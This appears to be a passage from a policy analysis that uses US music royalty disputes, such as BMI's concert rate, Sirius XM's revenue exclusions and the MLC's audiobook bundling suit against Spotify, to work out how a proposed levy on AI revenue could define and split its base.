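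He supported this with an economic argument. Two companies negotiating a contract both gain from terms that make the whole deal more valuable, so neither has a reason to choose a base that costs more to measure without adding value. The stronger side uses its power to get a better price instead. NACPA's economist had testified that no ideal base exists, since a broad base at a low rate can raise the same sum as a narrow base at a higher one. For the concert above, 0.6 percent of face value would also give BMI $6,000.

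Menashi also found that some of the new receipts did not reflect the value of the music. Stanton had compared box suites and VIP packages with the cables and satellites in the Music Choice case, because a fan had to pay the whole price to hear the concert from those seats. Menashi disagreed because VIP buyers want the food, drinks or backstage pass they pay extra for, while television subscribers do not want the cable itself. The ordinary ticket already covers the cost of putting on the concert. He made no such objection to service fees, which Stanton had found virtually impossible for a buyer to avoid.

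His other objection was practical. Venues usually sell box suites by the year, for sport as well as music. AEG's chief executive testified that about 294 of 300 suites were on annual contracts. Nobody had shown how to assign part of a contract to one concert. Promoters often don't receive this money and have no records of it. BMI's economist suggested that promoters could require venues to report it. Menashi answered that no sensible parties would agree to rewrite their contracts with third parties and check those parties' figures for so little benefit.

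BMI had warned that a face-value base lets Live Nation and AEG play a "revenue shell game", keeping ticket prices down while their ticketing businesses collect higher fees. Menashi answered that BMI could ask for a higher percentage instead. This would protect BMI's total income, but it would not treat promoters equally. If the large promoters moved a tenth of their ticket prices into fees, BMI would need a rate of 0.233 percent instead of 0.21 percent to collect the same amount from them. An independent promoter with no ticketing company would then pay 11 percent more, even though it had moved none of its prices into fees. Raising the percentage also depends on regular renegotiation. Congress might leave a levy's rate unchanged for decades, while companies could keep moving receipts every year.

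The rate failed for different reasons. Stanton had listed twelve implied rates, from 0.21 to 0.54 percent, and chosen 0.5 percent without explaining how much weight he gave each. Since the twelve averaged 0.44 percent, Menashi inferred that he had relied most on SESAC and Global Music Rights, the two smaller collectives. Stanton had reasoned that their prices came from freer bargaining because no consent decree covers them. Menashi replied that a small collective can also charge too much, because promoters need its catalogue and may not bother to fight a small fee. Prices for small catalogues are also hard to scale up. NACPA's economist showed that changing the estimate of Global Music Rights' market share by four percentage points would double the implied rate for BMI.

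Menashi also rejected comparisons with promoters outside NACPA, who had paid ASCAP 0.14 percentage points more than NACPA's members at about the same time. He saw no change in the business that would justify more than doubling the old rate. The licences left for comparison were from BMI, ASCAP, SESAC and possibly Global Music Rights, at 0.21, 0.27, 0.40 and 0.63 percent respectively. They average 0.38 percent, or 0.33 percent if the BMI and ASCAP licences count double. He imposed neither figure and sent the case back to Stanton to set a rate and explain it.

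BMI (2026) took some comfort in the court's acceptance that free-market rates can be part of the evidence. In April the Second Circuit refused to rehear the case. In June BMI's lawyers asked the Supreme Court for more time to prepare a petition (Edelman, Miller and colleagues, 2026, *Application for an Extension of Time*), and BMI filed the petition in August. The promoters waived their right to respond.

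### Satellite radio and SoundExchange

Satellite radio companies had a much more detailed definition of revenue, and it still led to a long lawsuit. The Copyright Royalty Board set royalties for 2007 to 2012 at 6 percent of gross revenues, rising to 8 percent. The judges wrote in the Federal Register (2008) that they chose a revenue fee because neither side had proposed a workable charge for each time a listener heard a recording. XM and Sirius had argued for a fee per broadcast. Their economist pointed out that this would preserve their incentive to buy better talk and sports programmes, whereas a percentage fee weakens it by giving record labels part of any extra income.

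The definition dealt with part of this problem by excluding some revenue. It started from revenue that the company recognised under generally accepted accounting principles, the standard American accounting rules, and counted American subscriptions and most advertising. It left out sales of receivers, services abroad, and programming that needed no licence or had a separate one. It also left out channels with only incidental music, provided the company offered them "for a separate charge". The judges added the same condition for data services, such as traffic reports, so that including one in the basic subscription would not reduce the royalty.

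In 2013, SoundExchange sued Sirius XM, the company formed when XM and Sirius merged in 2008, alleging that it had improperly subtracted two sums from the revenue on which it owed royalties. The first was an estimate of the revenue from recordings made before 15 February 1972, which federal copyright did not then cover. The second was the price difference between its Basic package and its Premier package, which had more talk channels but no more music. If Basic had cost $13 a month and Premier $17, Sirius XM would have paid royalties on $13 for both. At a royalty rate of 8 percent, that would have saved it 32 cents a month for each Premier subscriber.

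The district court found the exclusions ambiguous and asked the Board to interpret them. Both sides' accounting experts agreed that Sirius XM had booked its total subscription revenue correctly, but they disagreed about whether accounting rules could divide it. SoundExchange's expert, Thomas Lys, applied the rules for contracts that promise several separate items, but he admitted that Sirius XM's contract did not promise any particular programming. The Copyright Royalty Board's *Determination of Rates and Terms for Preexisting Subscription Services* (2017) found that those rules did not help, because they deal with items delivered at different times and a subscriber receives all the channels at once. With no accounting rule to follow, the judges required any exclusion to be reasonable.

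Under that standard, Sirius XM lost the argument over Premier because it had not offered the talk channels for a separate charge, only a larger package at a higher price. The company could exclude revenue from the old recordings, but it had calculated the amount using more than one method, and the judges left the district court to decide whether those methods were reasonable.

The parties settled first. SoundExchange (2018) announced that Sirius XM would pay $150 million for claims running from January 2007 to December 2017. The sum covered eleven years and included other claims, so it does not show what either exclusion was worth. But the case shows that defining a base as revenue under standard accounting rules helps little, because those rules gave both sides the same total but did not determine how much of it came from music.

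### Three tests for an AI levy

These cases suggest three tests for including a receipt in a levy's base. The payer should be able to trace it to the chargeable product, the payer should be able to see it in its own books, and it should be hard to move to an affiliate. A ticket's face value does well on all three, although a promoter can keep it low and let the fees rise. Box-suite income is difficult to trace to a concert, and promoters often cannot see it. A service fee is easy to trace, but a promoter with an affiliated ticketing company can have that company collect it instead.

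BMI could charge only the promoter that needed its licence, but legislators could impose a levy directly on the ticket seller. Similarly, an AI levy could apply to the company that collects the customer's money, even if another company built the model.

### Models sold through cloud companies

Customers can often buy access to a developer's model from the developer or through a cloud company, which bills them and keeps part of the price. Under American accounting rules, the company that controls a service before the customer receives it counts as the seller and books the full price as revenue, which is called gross booking. A company that only arranges the sale books its own cut. When the cloud company counts as the seller, the developer books only what the cloud company passes on, and accountants commonly describe that revenue as net.

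Suppose customers spend $100 million on a developer's model through a cloud company, which keeps $20 million. Before any levy, the developer ends up with $80 million whether its contract leads it to record the full $100 million as revenue and the cloud company's share as an expense, or to record only the $80 million. A 3 percent levy on recorded revenue would be $3 million in the first case and $2.4 million in the second.

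| | Developer books gross | Developer books net |
|---|---|---|
| Customers pay | $100 million | $100 million |
| Developer's revenue | $100 million | $80 million |
| Cloud company's revenue | $20 million | $100 million |
| 3 percent levy on the developer only | $3.0 million | $2.4 million |
| 3 percent levy on both companies' revenue | $3.6 million | $5.4 million |

If only developers paid the levy, the two companies could cut it by a fifth if the cloud company were the seller. If both paid, they would want the developer to be the seller instead. H.R. 10044 may create this second incentive because it covers companies that sell access to large models as well as those that develop them. Unless the final text exempts resale, some revenue could be taxed twice.

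The 2003 Music Choice decision suggests a better base, the price the final customer pays. If Congress applied the levy to that price once and collected it from whoever bills the customer, it would come to $3 million under both contracts. This base would also treat Google the same as its rivals. Google sells its Gemini models through its own cloud, so it has no wholesale price to report. A levy on only what developers receive would therefore favour developers that sell through other companies.

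The final price is also easy to trace because the company sending the bill has the records. Menashi's objection to the suites would matter only if the levy fell on a developer that never saw those bills. A cloud company can still combine model access with storage or other software in one charge, and someone then has to divide that charge.

### Revenue shares and computing credits

OpenAI has paid a share of its revenue to Microsoft, which invests in the company and also sells its models. If OpenAI's customers pay it $100 million and it owes Microsoft 20 percent, a levy on OpenAI's full receipts has a base of $100 million. Letting OpenAI deduct the $20 million because it doesn't keep that money would be a mistake, since developers could then ask their suppliers to replace ordinary bills with revenue shares. A landlord renting out a data centre, for example, might accept 10 percent of sales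 instead of rent, and the developer could deduct the payment.

It is simpler to charge OpenAI on the full $100 million and leave Microsoft's $20 million out of Microsoft's own base. Copying the satellite radio definition would create another problem, because it excludes royalties that the licensee receives for intellectual property. Those royalties are a minor item for a radio company, but the exclusion could exempt the fees other companies pay to license an AI developer's models.

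A cloud company might pay for access to a model with computing credits instead of cash. Credits are easy to see in the accounts but hard to value, since large customers rarely pay the list price for computing. If a developer accepted credits with a list price of $100 million and could have bought the same computing for $60 million, the credits' market value would be $60 million. The 2010 music rule would instead count the developer's own published price for the model access if that was below $60 million. A levy could use market value alone, so that a developer couldn't reduce its levy base by publishing a very low price.

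Credits are harder to trace when the cloud company also buys shares, because money that investors pay for new shares is not revenue. Suppose a cloud company wants to buy $80 million of model access and $200 million of shares. It could instead offer $50 million for the access and $230 million for the same shares. This would remove $30 million from the revenue base without changing the total either company paid or received. H.R. 10044 would count the value of some dealings between related companies, but whether that covers a deal like this depends on how large a shareholding makes two companies related.

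### A developer's own use, and advertising

A developer that uses its own model to write software or run a search engine receives no payment for that use. Wyden's deemed minimum would close the same gap for data centres. None of the royalty rules above covers such use, because they all start from something that the licensee or a related company receives. Congress could extend Wyden's cost-based method to models, or apply a market price, as Casar's token calculation would.

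Developers already have the records needed to value internal use at either market price or cost. At market price, a company that ran a million experiments on its own model would owe tax as if it had sold that work to customers, even if the research failed. A charge based on costs would be lower where the model is cheap to run, but it would depend on how the company splits its computing costs between its own use and its customers. Leaving internal use out would avoid both problems, but it would favour large companies that put models into their own products over small ones that sell access to other businesses.

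Advertising looks easier to classify. The satellite radio definition counts it, except on channels with only incidental music, whereas Stanton excluded concert sponsorship. The two decisions are consistent if the test is whether people came for the music. An advertisement beside a free chatbot's answers seems to belong in the base, since nobody would see it without the model, and the developer usually knows what the advertiser paid. If the developer sells the space through an agency, the music rules suggest capping the commission it can deduct and allowing no deduction when it owns the agency.

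The wording of H.R. 10044 could still exclude advertising income, because advertisers buy the attention of a chatbot's users, which may not count as an AI service. A developer could then earn billions from a free chatbot and owe nothing on those receipts, and the token calculation would matter only if it covers tokens that nobody buys. It is harder to decide how much income from search pages to count. When an AI summary appears above ordinary search results on a page with advertisements, the company would have earned some of the income without the summary, and its accounts will not show how much.

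## Splitting the price of a bundle

An office suite with an AI assistant raises the same problem as a search page with an AI summary, because the customer pays one price for the whole package. A levy on AI revenue therefore needs an allocation rule to decide how much of a bundle's price is subject to the levy. American music regulations have had a separate category for bundles since 2009, and a lawsuit between the MLC and Spotify over the current version is in its third year.

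### The section 115 formula

The current rule covers mechanical royalties from 2023 to 2027. Publishers and streaming services negotiated it to settle the rate proceeding known as Phonorecords IV, and the Copyright Royalty Board adopted it for the whole industry. A bundle, under this rule, is a music subscription that customers buy in a single transaction together with something else of "more than token value". The service calculates its music revenue like this:

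music revenue = price of the bundle × (price of the music alone ÷ sum of the prices of each part alone)

In a brief to the court, Spotify (2024) quoted the regulation's example of a service that separately sells music for $10 a month and another product for $5. Two-thirds of the bundle's revenue counts as music revenue, so $12,000 of bundle sales would include $8,000 of music revenue. The formula applies any discount to both products at the same percentage. A customer who buys both for $12 instead of $15 saves 20 percent, and the music revenue is also 20 percent lower, at $8 instead of $10.

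If a product has no price of its own, the service must use the average U.S. price of the most closely comparable product, or of several if several are comparable. If nothing is reasonably comparable, it may use "another good faith, reasonable measure of the market value". The service makes the first estimate of this value, which reduces its own bill, in monthly reports that it certifies to the MLC.

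### Spotify adds audiobooks

In November 2023 Spotify added 15 hours of audiobook listening a month to its American Premium plans without raising the price. On 1 March 2024 it launched a separate plan, Audiobooks Access, with the same 15 hours plus music with advertisements for $9.99 a month. Spotify then started reporting Premium to the MLC as a bundle, with the music valued at $10.99 and the audiobooks at $9.99.

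That June it raised the price of an individual Premium plan to $11.99. Existing subscribers could move to a new plan called Basic, which was Premium without the audiobooks, at the old price of $10.99.

The formula gave music 10.99 ÷ (10.99 + 9.99), or 52.4 percent, of the revenue from an individual plan, so $6.28 of each $11.99 payment counted as music revenue. Before March 2024 the whole payment had counted, apart from some permitted deductions. Spotify used the same $9.99 for audiobooks in its larger plans, so music's share was higher there, at 60 percent for couples and 63 percent for families. The judge's order of September 2025 describes music's share as falling to as little as 37 percent, but in the MLC's complaint 37 percent is the reduction for the family plan.

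The Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC) sued on 16 May 2024, arguing in its *Complaint* (2024) that Premium was not a bundle, because subscribers were getting the same service at the same price and only Spotify's description of it had changed.

Spotify answered that audiobooks are a separate product from music, and it saw no reason to pay songwriters a share of what customers spent on them. Americans spend more than $2 billion a year on audiobooks, and Premium subscribers could choose from over 200,000 titles. Amazon's Audible was charging $7.95 and $14.95 a month for its two plans. Spotify was also paying a new group of rights holders, audiobook authors and publishers. Its lawyers compared the formula to a travel agent's package. If a $300 flight and a $300 hotel room sell together for $500, they argued, it makes sense to attribute $250 to the flight.

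Spotify could also point out that the publishers had agreed to the rule. In 2022 their trade association, the National Music Publishers' Association (NMPA), posted an article that listed "favorable language on bundles" among the concessions that had won songwriters a record streaming rate. A witness for the publishers had testified in the same proceeding that music sold with other products "should be treated as bundles".

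Judge Analisa Torres dismissed the case on 29 January 2025. According to a later Spotify brief (Spotify, 2026), she reasoned that "other products or services" has its ordinary meaning and that audiobooks are plainly not music. She found it irrelevant that Spotify had added them before it sold them separately, because the rule provides for comparable products, which implies that some parts of a bundle will have no separate price. She also reasoned that token value means minimal or symbolic value, and that 15 hours of audiobooks are worth money to many people. Complete Music Update's *Judge throws out MLC’s audiobooks bundle lawsuit* reports that Torres saw "intuitive appeal" in the MLC's argument that an extra Spotify had given away was worth nothing, but rejected it.

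She was probably right about the text. "More than token" is a low bar, and companies often add valuable things to a subscription without charging for them at first. But almost any extra can clear that bar, and once the audiobooks had, the formula valued 15 hours of them at nearly as much as unlimited music. The size of the royalty depended much more on the $9.99 price than on whether the audiobooks were more than token.

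### The argument over $9.99

Torres had dismissed the case for good, but the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC) asked her to reopen it to challenge the valuation of the audiobooks. She agreed in March 2025 to consider an amended complaint and allowed it in September. The MLC's *First Amended Complaint* (2025) accepts for the sake of argument that Premium is a bundle and works through the regulation's methods of valuing the audiobooks.

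The MLC argues that the price of Audiobooks Access isn't a standalone price for audiobooks, because subscribers also get music, and that no rival service is comparable. Audible Plus and Kobo Plus Listen offer unlimited listening for about $8 a month, and other services sell a monthly credit that buys one book, of any length, to keep. A Premium subscriber gets 15 hours a month, which isn't enough to finish 36 of the 100 books on Audible's bestseller chart. That leaves the good-faith measure, which the MLC argues must be well below $9.99 because people can buy unlimited listening for less.

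Its best evidence is Spotify's own price list. An individual Premium plan costs $11.99, $1 more than Basic, and the only difference is the audiobooks. If the audiobooks are worth $1, music's share is 10.99 ÷ (10.99 + 1.00), or about 92 percent, and $10.99 of each $11.99 counts as music revenue.

The MLC also alleges that Spotify launched Audiobooks Access mainly to create a price it could use in the formula. Spotify announced the plan in a 150-word press release, left it off the list of plans on its homepage for months, and sold it only in the United States. In nine other countries it offers audiobooks only to Premium subscribers.

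Spotify argues that anyone can already listen to its music free with advertisements, so a customer who pays $9.99 for Audiobooks Access must be paying for the books. It also pointed to Audible Standard, which costs $9.99 and provides one audiobook a month. Its answer to the amended complaint, as reported in Boles (2026), *Spotify kept $592m via audiobook bundling, column says*, cited more expensive rivals too, including Audible Premium Plus at $14.95. Using that price would have cut music's share to 42 percent. Spotify added that even using the price of the cheapest service the MLC cites, $7.95, would raise royalties only a little. Music's share of an individual plan would then be 58 percent, and the revenue that counts would rise by about 68 cents a month.

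Torres was sceptical of Spotify's main argument when she allowed the new complaint. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) found it plausible that Audiobooks Access is itself a bundle, so its price would not be a standalone price for anything. Customers may also pay extra to have their books and music in one app. Audible Standard differs because its one book might last far more or far less than 15 hours. At that stage she had to accept the MLC's factual claims as true, so she did not decide what the audiobooks are worth.

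The $1 difference is weaker evidence than it looks. Premium also costs $2 more than Audiobooks Access, mainly for music without advertisements and with full control over what plays. The MLC's method would therefore put the value of the audiobooks at $1 and of the better music at $2, in a plan that costs $11.99. Spotify sets these prices partly to steer people towards Premium, and it offers Basic only to existing subscribers. The audiobooks are probably worth more than $1 and less than the $8 that others charge for unlimited listening. If they were worth $4, for example, 73 percent of the revenue would count.

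The MLC has a separate claim about Audiobooks Access itself. Spotify reports that plan together with its free service, so none of the $9.99 subscription counts as music revenue. This is consistent with Spotify's view that the music in the plan is free. But if Torres rules that Audiobooks Access is a bundle, Spotify will owe royalties on part of that subscription and will no longer be able to use its $9.99 price to split Premium's revenue.

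When less of a bundle's price counts as music revenue, the mechanical royalty can fall by a larger percentage than the revenue does. In 2025 the rate was 15.25 percent of revenue, but a service subtracts what it pays to ASCAP, BMI and the other performing rights organisations before it pays the MLC. If those payments come to 60 cents a month for one subscriber and $10.99 of the subscription counts as revenue, the 15.25 percent is $1.68 and the MLC gets $1.08. If $6.28 counts, the 15.25 percent is 96 cents and the MLC gets 36 cents. Revenue is 43 percent lower in the second case, and the mechanical royalty is two-thirds lower.

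This assumes that the percentage of revenue determines the payment. The regulation also has a calculation based on what the service pays record labels, and a minimum per subscriber. Because of these, Spotify has claimed, a lower price for audiobooks would not change what it owes. According to the MLC's analysis, taking even $1 off the $9.99 would raise royalties significantly.

The two sides seem closer on the total at stake. Spotify estimated that it would owe about €256 million, roughly $290 million, for the sixteen months to June 2025 if the MLC won in full. The NMPA said in June 2026 that the change had cost songwriters and publishers about $480 million since March 2024. Both figures come to about $18 million a month. Claims Journal (2025) attributes an earlier, lower estimate of about $150 million for 2025 to Billboard. Spotify says its direct deals with some large publishers would offset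 part of any award.

On 1 September 2026 Torres refused to let the MLC appeal the bundle ruling before the rest of the case is over. Hypebot's *Spotify and The MLC Both Score Wins in Latest Royalty Ruling* reports that she also struck out one of Spotify's defences, that the MLC had unfairly singled it out while ignoring similar reporting by other services. The law does not require the MLC to pursue every service in the same way at the same time. As of early December the court had not decided what the audiobooks were worth. The rule may change before the case ends. Publishers and streaming services filed their proposals for 2028 to 2032 in October, and Music Business Worldwide's *Here’s exactly what Amazon, Spotify, Apple and other streaming services want to pay songwriters* (2026) describes bundling as their biggest point of conflict since the 2022 settlement. Similar disputes have arisen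 in satellite radio, where SoundExchange sued Sirius XM in 2023 over packages that combine satellite and streaming.

### Counting the whole price

The licence for cable companies avoids these arguments by not splitting the price. Section 111 applies its percentages to receipts for basic broadcast service, but by the early 1980s many companies were selling broadcast stations in the same package, or tier, as cable-only channels. The Copyright Office told them to count the full price of any tier that included a broadcast signal. The companies wanted to count only the part attributable to broadcast stations, and a district court agreed. The D.C. Circuit reversed that decision in 1988, in *Cablevision Systems Development Co. v. Motion Picture Association of America*, because it found the statute unclear and the Copyright Office's reading reasonable.

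The rule is easy to check, because an auditor needs only the tier's price and its list of channels. But a company that sells ten broadcast stations and thirty cable channels together for $40 pays royalties on the full $40, including the part unrelated to the copyrights it is licensing. If it sold the broadcast stations separately for $15 and the cable channels for $25, it would pay royalties only on the $15.

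### Who gets the discount

Before the present formula, the Copyright Royalty Board tried two others in Phonorecords III, the proceeding that set mechanical rates for 2018 to 2022. The Board's initial decision kept an older definition, under which a service took the price of the bundle and subtracted the standalone price of everything in it except the music. Its final decision replaced this with the standalone price of the music, up to the price of the bundle. The D.C. Circuit later set aside the change because the Board had not explained its authority to make it.

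Suppose a company sells music for $10 and a delivery service for $12, and offers the two together for $12. Subtracting the delivery service's price from the bundle price leaves no music revenue, although some customers may have joined for the music. Counting the music at its own price gives $10 of music revenue and leaves $2 for the delivery service. The present formula splits the $12 in proportion to the separate prices, which gives $5.45 of music revenue.

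All three formulas give the same result when a bundle has no discount. Here the discount is $10, because the two products cost $22 separately and $12 together. Subtraction takes the whole discount out of the music's share, using the music's own price takes it all out of the delivery service's share, and the present formula divides it in proportion to the separate prices. None of these is economically correct, because the price of a bundle does not show which product the customer would have given up. The proportional split is an obvious compromise in a negotiated settlement, but it requires a believable price for every product, while each of the other two formulas can do without some of those prices.

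Incremental pricing values the chargeable product at the extra amount a customer pays for a plan that includes it, compared with the same plan without it. The MLC uses this method to value audiobooks at $1. The method gives the same result as subtraction when the company sells the rest of the bundle as a separate plan. The result depends on which product the calculation adds last. At Spotify's prices, the audiobooks are worth $1 if they come last, and the better music is worth $2 if it comes last.

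### An AI assistant in an office suite

Suppose a company sells an office suite for $20 a month, an AI assistant for $20, and the two together for $30. It owes a levy on AI revenue, so it wants as little of the $30 as possible to count. The section 115 formula would count half, or $15, so a 3 percent levy would be 45 cents a month per customer.

The company can lower the base without changing what bundle customers pay. If it raises the suite's list price to $30, the assistant's share becomes 20 ÷ 50 and the base falls to $12. If it instead cuts the assistant's list price to $5, the share becomes 5 ÷ 25 and the base falls to $6. It could also do what Spotify did and add a separately priced product, such as online storage at $20, which would make the share 20 ÷ 60 and the base $10. The table compares the four formulas, with the bundle at $30 throughout.

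| Rule | Starting prices | Suite's list price raised to $30 | Assistant's list price cut to $5 | $20 storage added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional split (section 115) | $15 | $12 | $6 | $10 |
| Whole price (cable licence) | $30 | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| Bundle price minus the other products (initial decision in Phonorecords III) | $10 | $0 | $10 | $0 |
| Assistant's own price, up to the bundle price (final decision in Phonorecords III) | $20 | $20 | $5 | $20 |

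Incremental pricing also gives $10 at the starting prices. Cutting the assistant's list price doesn't change that amount, but raising the suite's price to $30 reduces it to zero. Incremental pricing works better than subtraction when the company adds the storage, provided it adds the storage to the suite as well, because the suite would still cost $20 and the bundle $30, a difference of $10.

Some of these moves would cost the company more than they saved. Suppose it has a million customers who buy only the assistant. Cutting the price from $20 to $5 would lose $15 million a month, unless the lower price brought in many new customers. At a 3 percent levy, the smaller base would save 27 cents a month on each bundle, so the company would need more than 55 million bundle customers to break even. At the music rate of 15.25 percent, it would need only about 11 million. A low levy rate therefore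 gives some protection against these moves.

The moves that cost a company little money rely on a standalone price that almost nobody pays. If the suite alone and the bundle both cost $30, no sensible customer will buy the suite alone, so the company loses little by listing it at that price. Audiobooks Access probably had such a price, given how little Spotify did to sell it. A levy could guard against this by accepting a standalone price only if a minimum number of customers pay it, and by using the average they pay instead of the list price.

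The whole-price rule resists every change in the table, but it would greatly enlarge the base. Software companies now put AI features into ordinary products such as email and photo editing, and a company that added even a small feature would owe the levy on the whole subscription. Lawmakers would need an exception for trivial features, and companies would argue that their AI was worth almost nothing, the opposite of Spotify's argument about audiobooks. A company could also sell the suite for $28 and offer the assistant as a $2 extra, so that only $2 counted. The law could prevent this by counting the price of everything a customer must buy to get the assistant.

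### Google's and Microsoft's prices

In January 2025 Google stopped selling its Gemini assistant as a $20 addition to its business office suite, Google Workspace, and included it in the standard plans. The Business Standard plan went from $12 to $14 per user per month. At those prices the section 115 formula would count 20/32 of the $14, or $8.75. Subtraction and incremental pricing would both count $2. A rule based on the assistant's own price would count the whole $14, because that price was higher than the bundle's. The cable rule would also count the whole $14. A 3 percent levy would therefore range from 6 to 42 cents per user per month.

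The assistant was probably worth more than $2 and less than $20. The $2 increase applied to all of Google's customers, including those who had no use for Gemini, so it could not be large. The customers who had been paying $20 were the ones who wanted Gemini most. This disagreement would also get harder to settle over time from Google's list prices alone, because Google no longer sold the assistant separately or the suite without it. A tax office would have to use the prices of comparable products. When Google made the change, Microsoft was charging businesses $30 a month for its own assistant, Copilot. Splitting Google's new $14 price in proportion to that $30 and the suite's old $12 would give a base of $10.

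Microsoft made a similar change to its consumer plans in the same month. It added Copilot to Microsoft 365 Personal, which includes Word and Excel, and raised the price from $6.99 to $9.99 a month. Existing subscribers who did not want Copilot could switch to a "Classic" plan at the old price, much like Spotify's Basic. Under incremental pricing, $3 of the new price would count as AI revenue. Under the section 115 formula, $7.40 would count if the calculation used the $20 price of Copilot Pro, which was then sold separately. But Copilot Pro allowed far more AI use than Personal, which had a limited monthly allowance. Microsoft could argue that the two AI services are not comparable, as the MLC argues about Audible's plans.

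In October 2025 Microsoft launched a larger consumer plan, Microsoft 365 Premium, which combined the office software with the fuller version of the assistant for $19.99, a cent less than Copilot Pro had cost alone. If a tax office started from the assistant and added the office software, it would assign no value to the software and count the whole price as AI revenue. If it started from the office software, it would count much less as AI revenue. An incremental rule would have to specify which product is added last, and for a levy on AI that should be the assistant, since the question is how much revenue the AI adds.

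Incremental pricing is the most defensible of these rules for an office suite, but only while the company sells a real alternative without the assistant. A levy could use the difference in price if that alternative is open to new customers and a substantial number of them choose it. Otherwise the levy could count the whole price of the bundle, which would give the company a reason to keep the alternative on sale. The company could still try to shrink the base by pricing the two plans close together, at $13.50 and $14, for example. But most new customers would then pay the extra 50 cents for the assistant, and the company would lose the right to use the difference.

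## Percentages, unit charges and minimum payments

A company that owes a percentage of its revenue can reduce the payment by repricing a bundle, sending receipts to an affiliate, or charging customers less. Some American licences use a plain percentage despite this risk. Radio stations pay one to BMI, and satellite radio pays one to SoundExchange. For online music, royalty judges and the companies that settle before them have usually preferred either a charge for each use or a percentage with a minimum payment calculated another way.

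### A charge for each performance

Webcasters, which stream music much as a radio station broadcasts it, pay labels and performers for each performance. A performance is one recording played to one listener, so a song that reaches 1,000 listeners counts as 1,000 performances. The Copyright Royalty Board chose this unit for commercial webcasters in Web II, its 2007 decision covering 2006 to 2010.

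Both main sides had included a percentage of revenue in their proposals. SoundExchange asked for the greater of 30 percent of a webcaster's gross revenue and a charge per performance that would rise to $0.0019 by 2010. DiMA, a trade group that represented the large webcasters, wanted each of them to be able to choose 5.5 percent of streaming revenue, $0.00025 per performance, or a charge per hour of listening. A webcaster with $1 million of revenue and 100 million performances in 2010 would have owed $300,000 under SoundExchange's proposal and could have chosen to pay $25,000 under DiMA's.

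The most basic of the judges' five reasons for leaving revenue out was that it is only "a proxy" for use, in the words of DiMA's own economist, Adam Jaffe, because a webcaster's income also depends on things that have nothing to do with music. Three others concerned measurement. Some webcasters earned most of their money from talk or sport, so somebody would have to separate out the income from music. The parties could not agree on a definition of revenue, which SoundExchange wanted to extend to software fees and sales of data. Any definition would also cause arguments in audits, whereas webcasters already had to keep records of the recordings they played.

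The remaining reason was that neither proposal reliably tied payment to the amount of music used, though economists on both sides agreed that a webcaster should pay more if it used more music. SoundExchange's formula could have given labels a share of income that came from a popular presenter or a good manager. DiMA's could have let a badly run webcaster use a lot of music and pay very little. The Librarian of Congress had raised a similar concern in 2002, when approving an earlier charge per performance, that a webcaster might play music heavily and earn almost nothing. A webcaster can also do this on purpose, by keeping its service free while it builds an audience.

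Once the judges had dropped the revenue measure, they no longer needed a greater-of formula. They also turned down SoundExchange's request for a minimum of $1.37 per subscriber, because they thought it duplicated the charge per performance. They said, however, that the parties might still develop a workable revenue measure later.

A charge per performance leaves the webcaster with all the commercial risk. Suppose a free webcaster has an average audience of 1,000 people day and night, and plays 12 recordings an hour. At $0.0025 per performance, it owes about $263,000 a year. If it earns $200,000 from advertising, the royalty exceeds its income, while 5 percent of its revenue would be $10,000. Five small webcasters asked to pay 5 percent of revenue in Web II. The judges replied that they could not guarantee every entrant a profit, and that nobody had shown them how to tell a small webcaster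 from a large one. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Royalty Rates for “Small” Webcasters* explains that in 2002 Congress let qualifying companies choose to pay a percentage of their revenue or expenses instead of the per-performance charge.

Later proceedings continued to set the royalty per performance. The rate rose from $0.0019 in 2011 to $0.0023 in 2015, according to the Copyright Royalty Board's *Final Determination of Rates and Terms*. By 2025, it was $0.0025 for free services and $0.0032 for subscription services, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Royalty fees for the public performance of sound recordings*. Commercial radio stations that stream their broadcasts pay a separate rate, which their trade association negotiated with SoundExchange. Radio World's *NAB, SoundExchange Set Royalty Terms for Streaming Commercial Radio* lists it as 28 cents per hundred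 streams in 2026, rising by a cent a year to 32 cents in 2030.

Congress also requires webcasters to pay a minimum fee, however small their audience. SoundExchange's *2026 Commercial Webcaster Memo* (2025) sets it at $1,000 a year for each station or channel, up to $100,000. At the rate for free services, four people listening around the clock for a year would generate slightly more than $1,000 in royalties. Student stations pay a flat fee, which the Copyright Royalty Board's *Determination of Rates and Terms for Digital Performance of Sound Recordings* (2026) sets at $800 for 2026. The fee covers up to 160,000 listener-hours a month on each channel. A station that exceeds the limit pays per performance, and if it cannot count its performances, it may assume 12 recordings an hour.

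Like a webcaster, an AI developer already measures use, since it counts tokens to bill customers. The difficulty is deciding what each token is worth.

### The streaming formula

Spotify, Apple Music and other services that let listeners pick each song pay mechanical royalties under a more elaborate rule. It combines a percentage of revenue with a share of what the service pays record labels, and adds a minimum per subscriber. The rule for 2023 to 2027 appears in the eCFR's *Royalty rates and calculations*, part of the government's online edition of its regulations. For an ordinary subscription that works on a phone, the steps are:

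1. The service takes a percentage of its revenue, which was 15.1 percent in 2023, 15.2 in 2024 and 15.25 in 2025. It is 15.3 percent in 2026 and will be 15.35 in 2027. The service then takes 26.2 percent of its payments to record labels, or $1.10 per subscriber if that is less. It keeps the larger of the two results.
2. It subtracts the performance royalties it pays to ASCAP, BMI and the other performing rights organisations for the same music.
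3. It compares what is left with a floor of 60 cents per subscriber and pays the larger amount.
4. The MLC divides the money among songs according to how often people played them. A song that runs between five and six minutes counts as 1.2 plays.

The table covers one month in 2026 for an invented service with a million subscribers and $600,000 of performance royalties. In the first column, the service charges $10 and pays the labels $5.5 million. In the second, it cuts its price to $6 to attract customers, and the labels accept $4.5 million. In the third, it charges $10 again but adds a fitness app and counts only half of the price as music revenue. Under the separate terms for bundles, the royalty calculation uses 24.5 percent of label payments with no cap per subscriber, and the floor is 33 cents per active subscriber.

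| | $10 plan | Price cut to $6 | $10 bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music revenue | $10,000,000 | $6,000,000 | $5,000,000 |
| 15.3 percent of revenue | $1,530,000 | $918,000 | $765,000 |
| Share of label payments | $1,100,000 | $1,100,000 | $1,347,500 |
| Larger of the two | $1,530,000 | $1,100,000 | $1,347,500 |
| After performance royalties | $930,000 | $500,000 | $747,500 |
| Floor | $600,000 | $600,000 | $330,000 |
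| **Mechanical royalty** | **$930,000** | **$600,000** | **$747,500** |

The percentage of revenue always determines the payment for the $10 plan, because the label calculation is capped at $1.10 per subscriber and 15.3 percent of revenue exceeds that at any price above $7.19. After the price cut, the label calculation gives more than the percentage, and the floor raises the payment further. Without the label calculation and the floor, the service would have owed $318,000 instead of $600,000.

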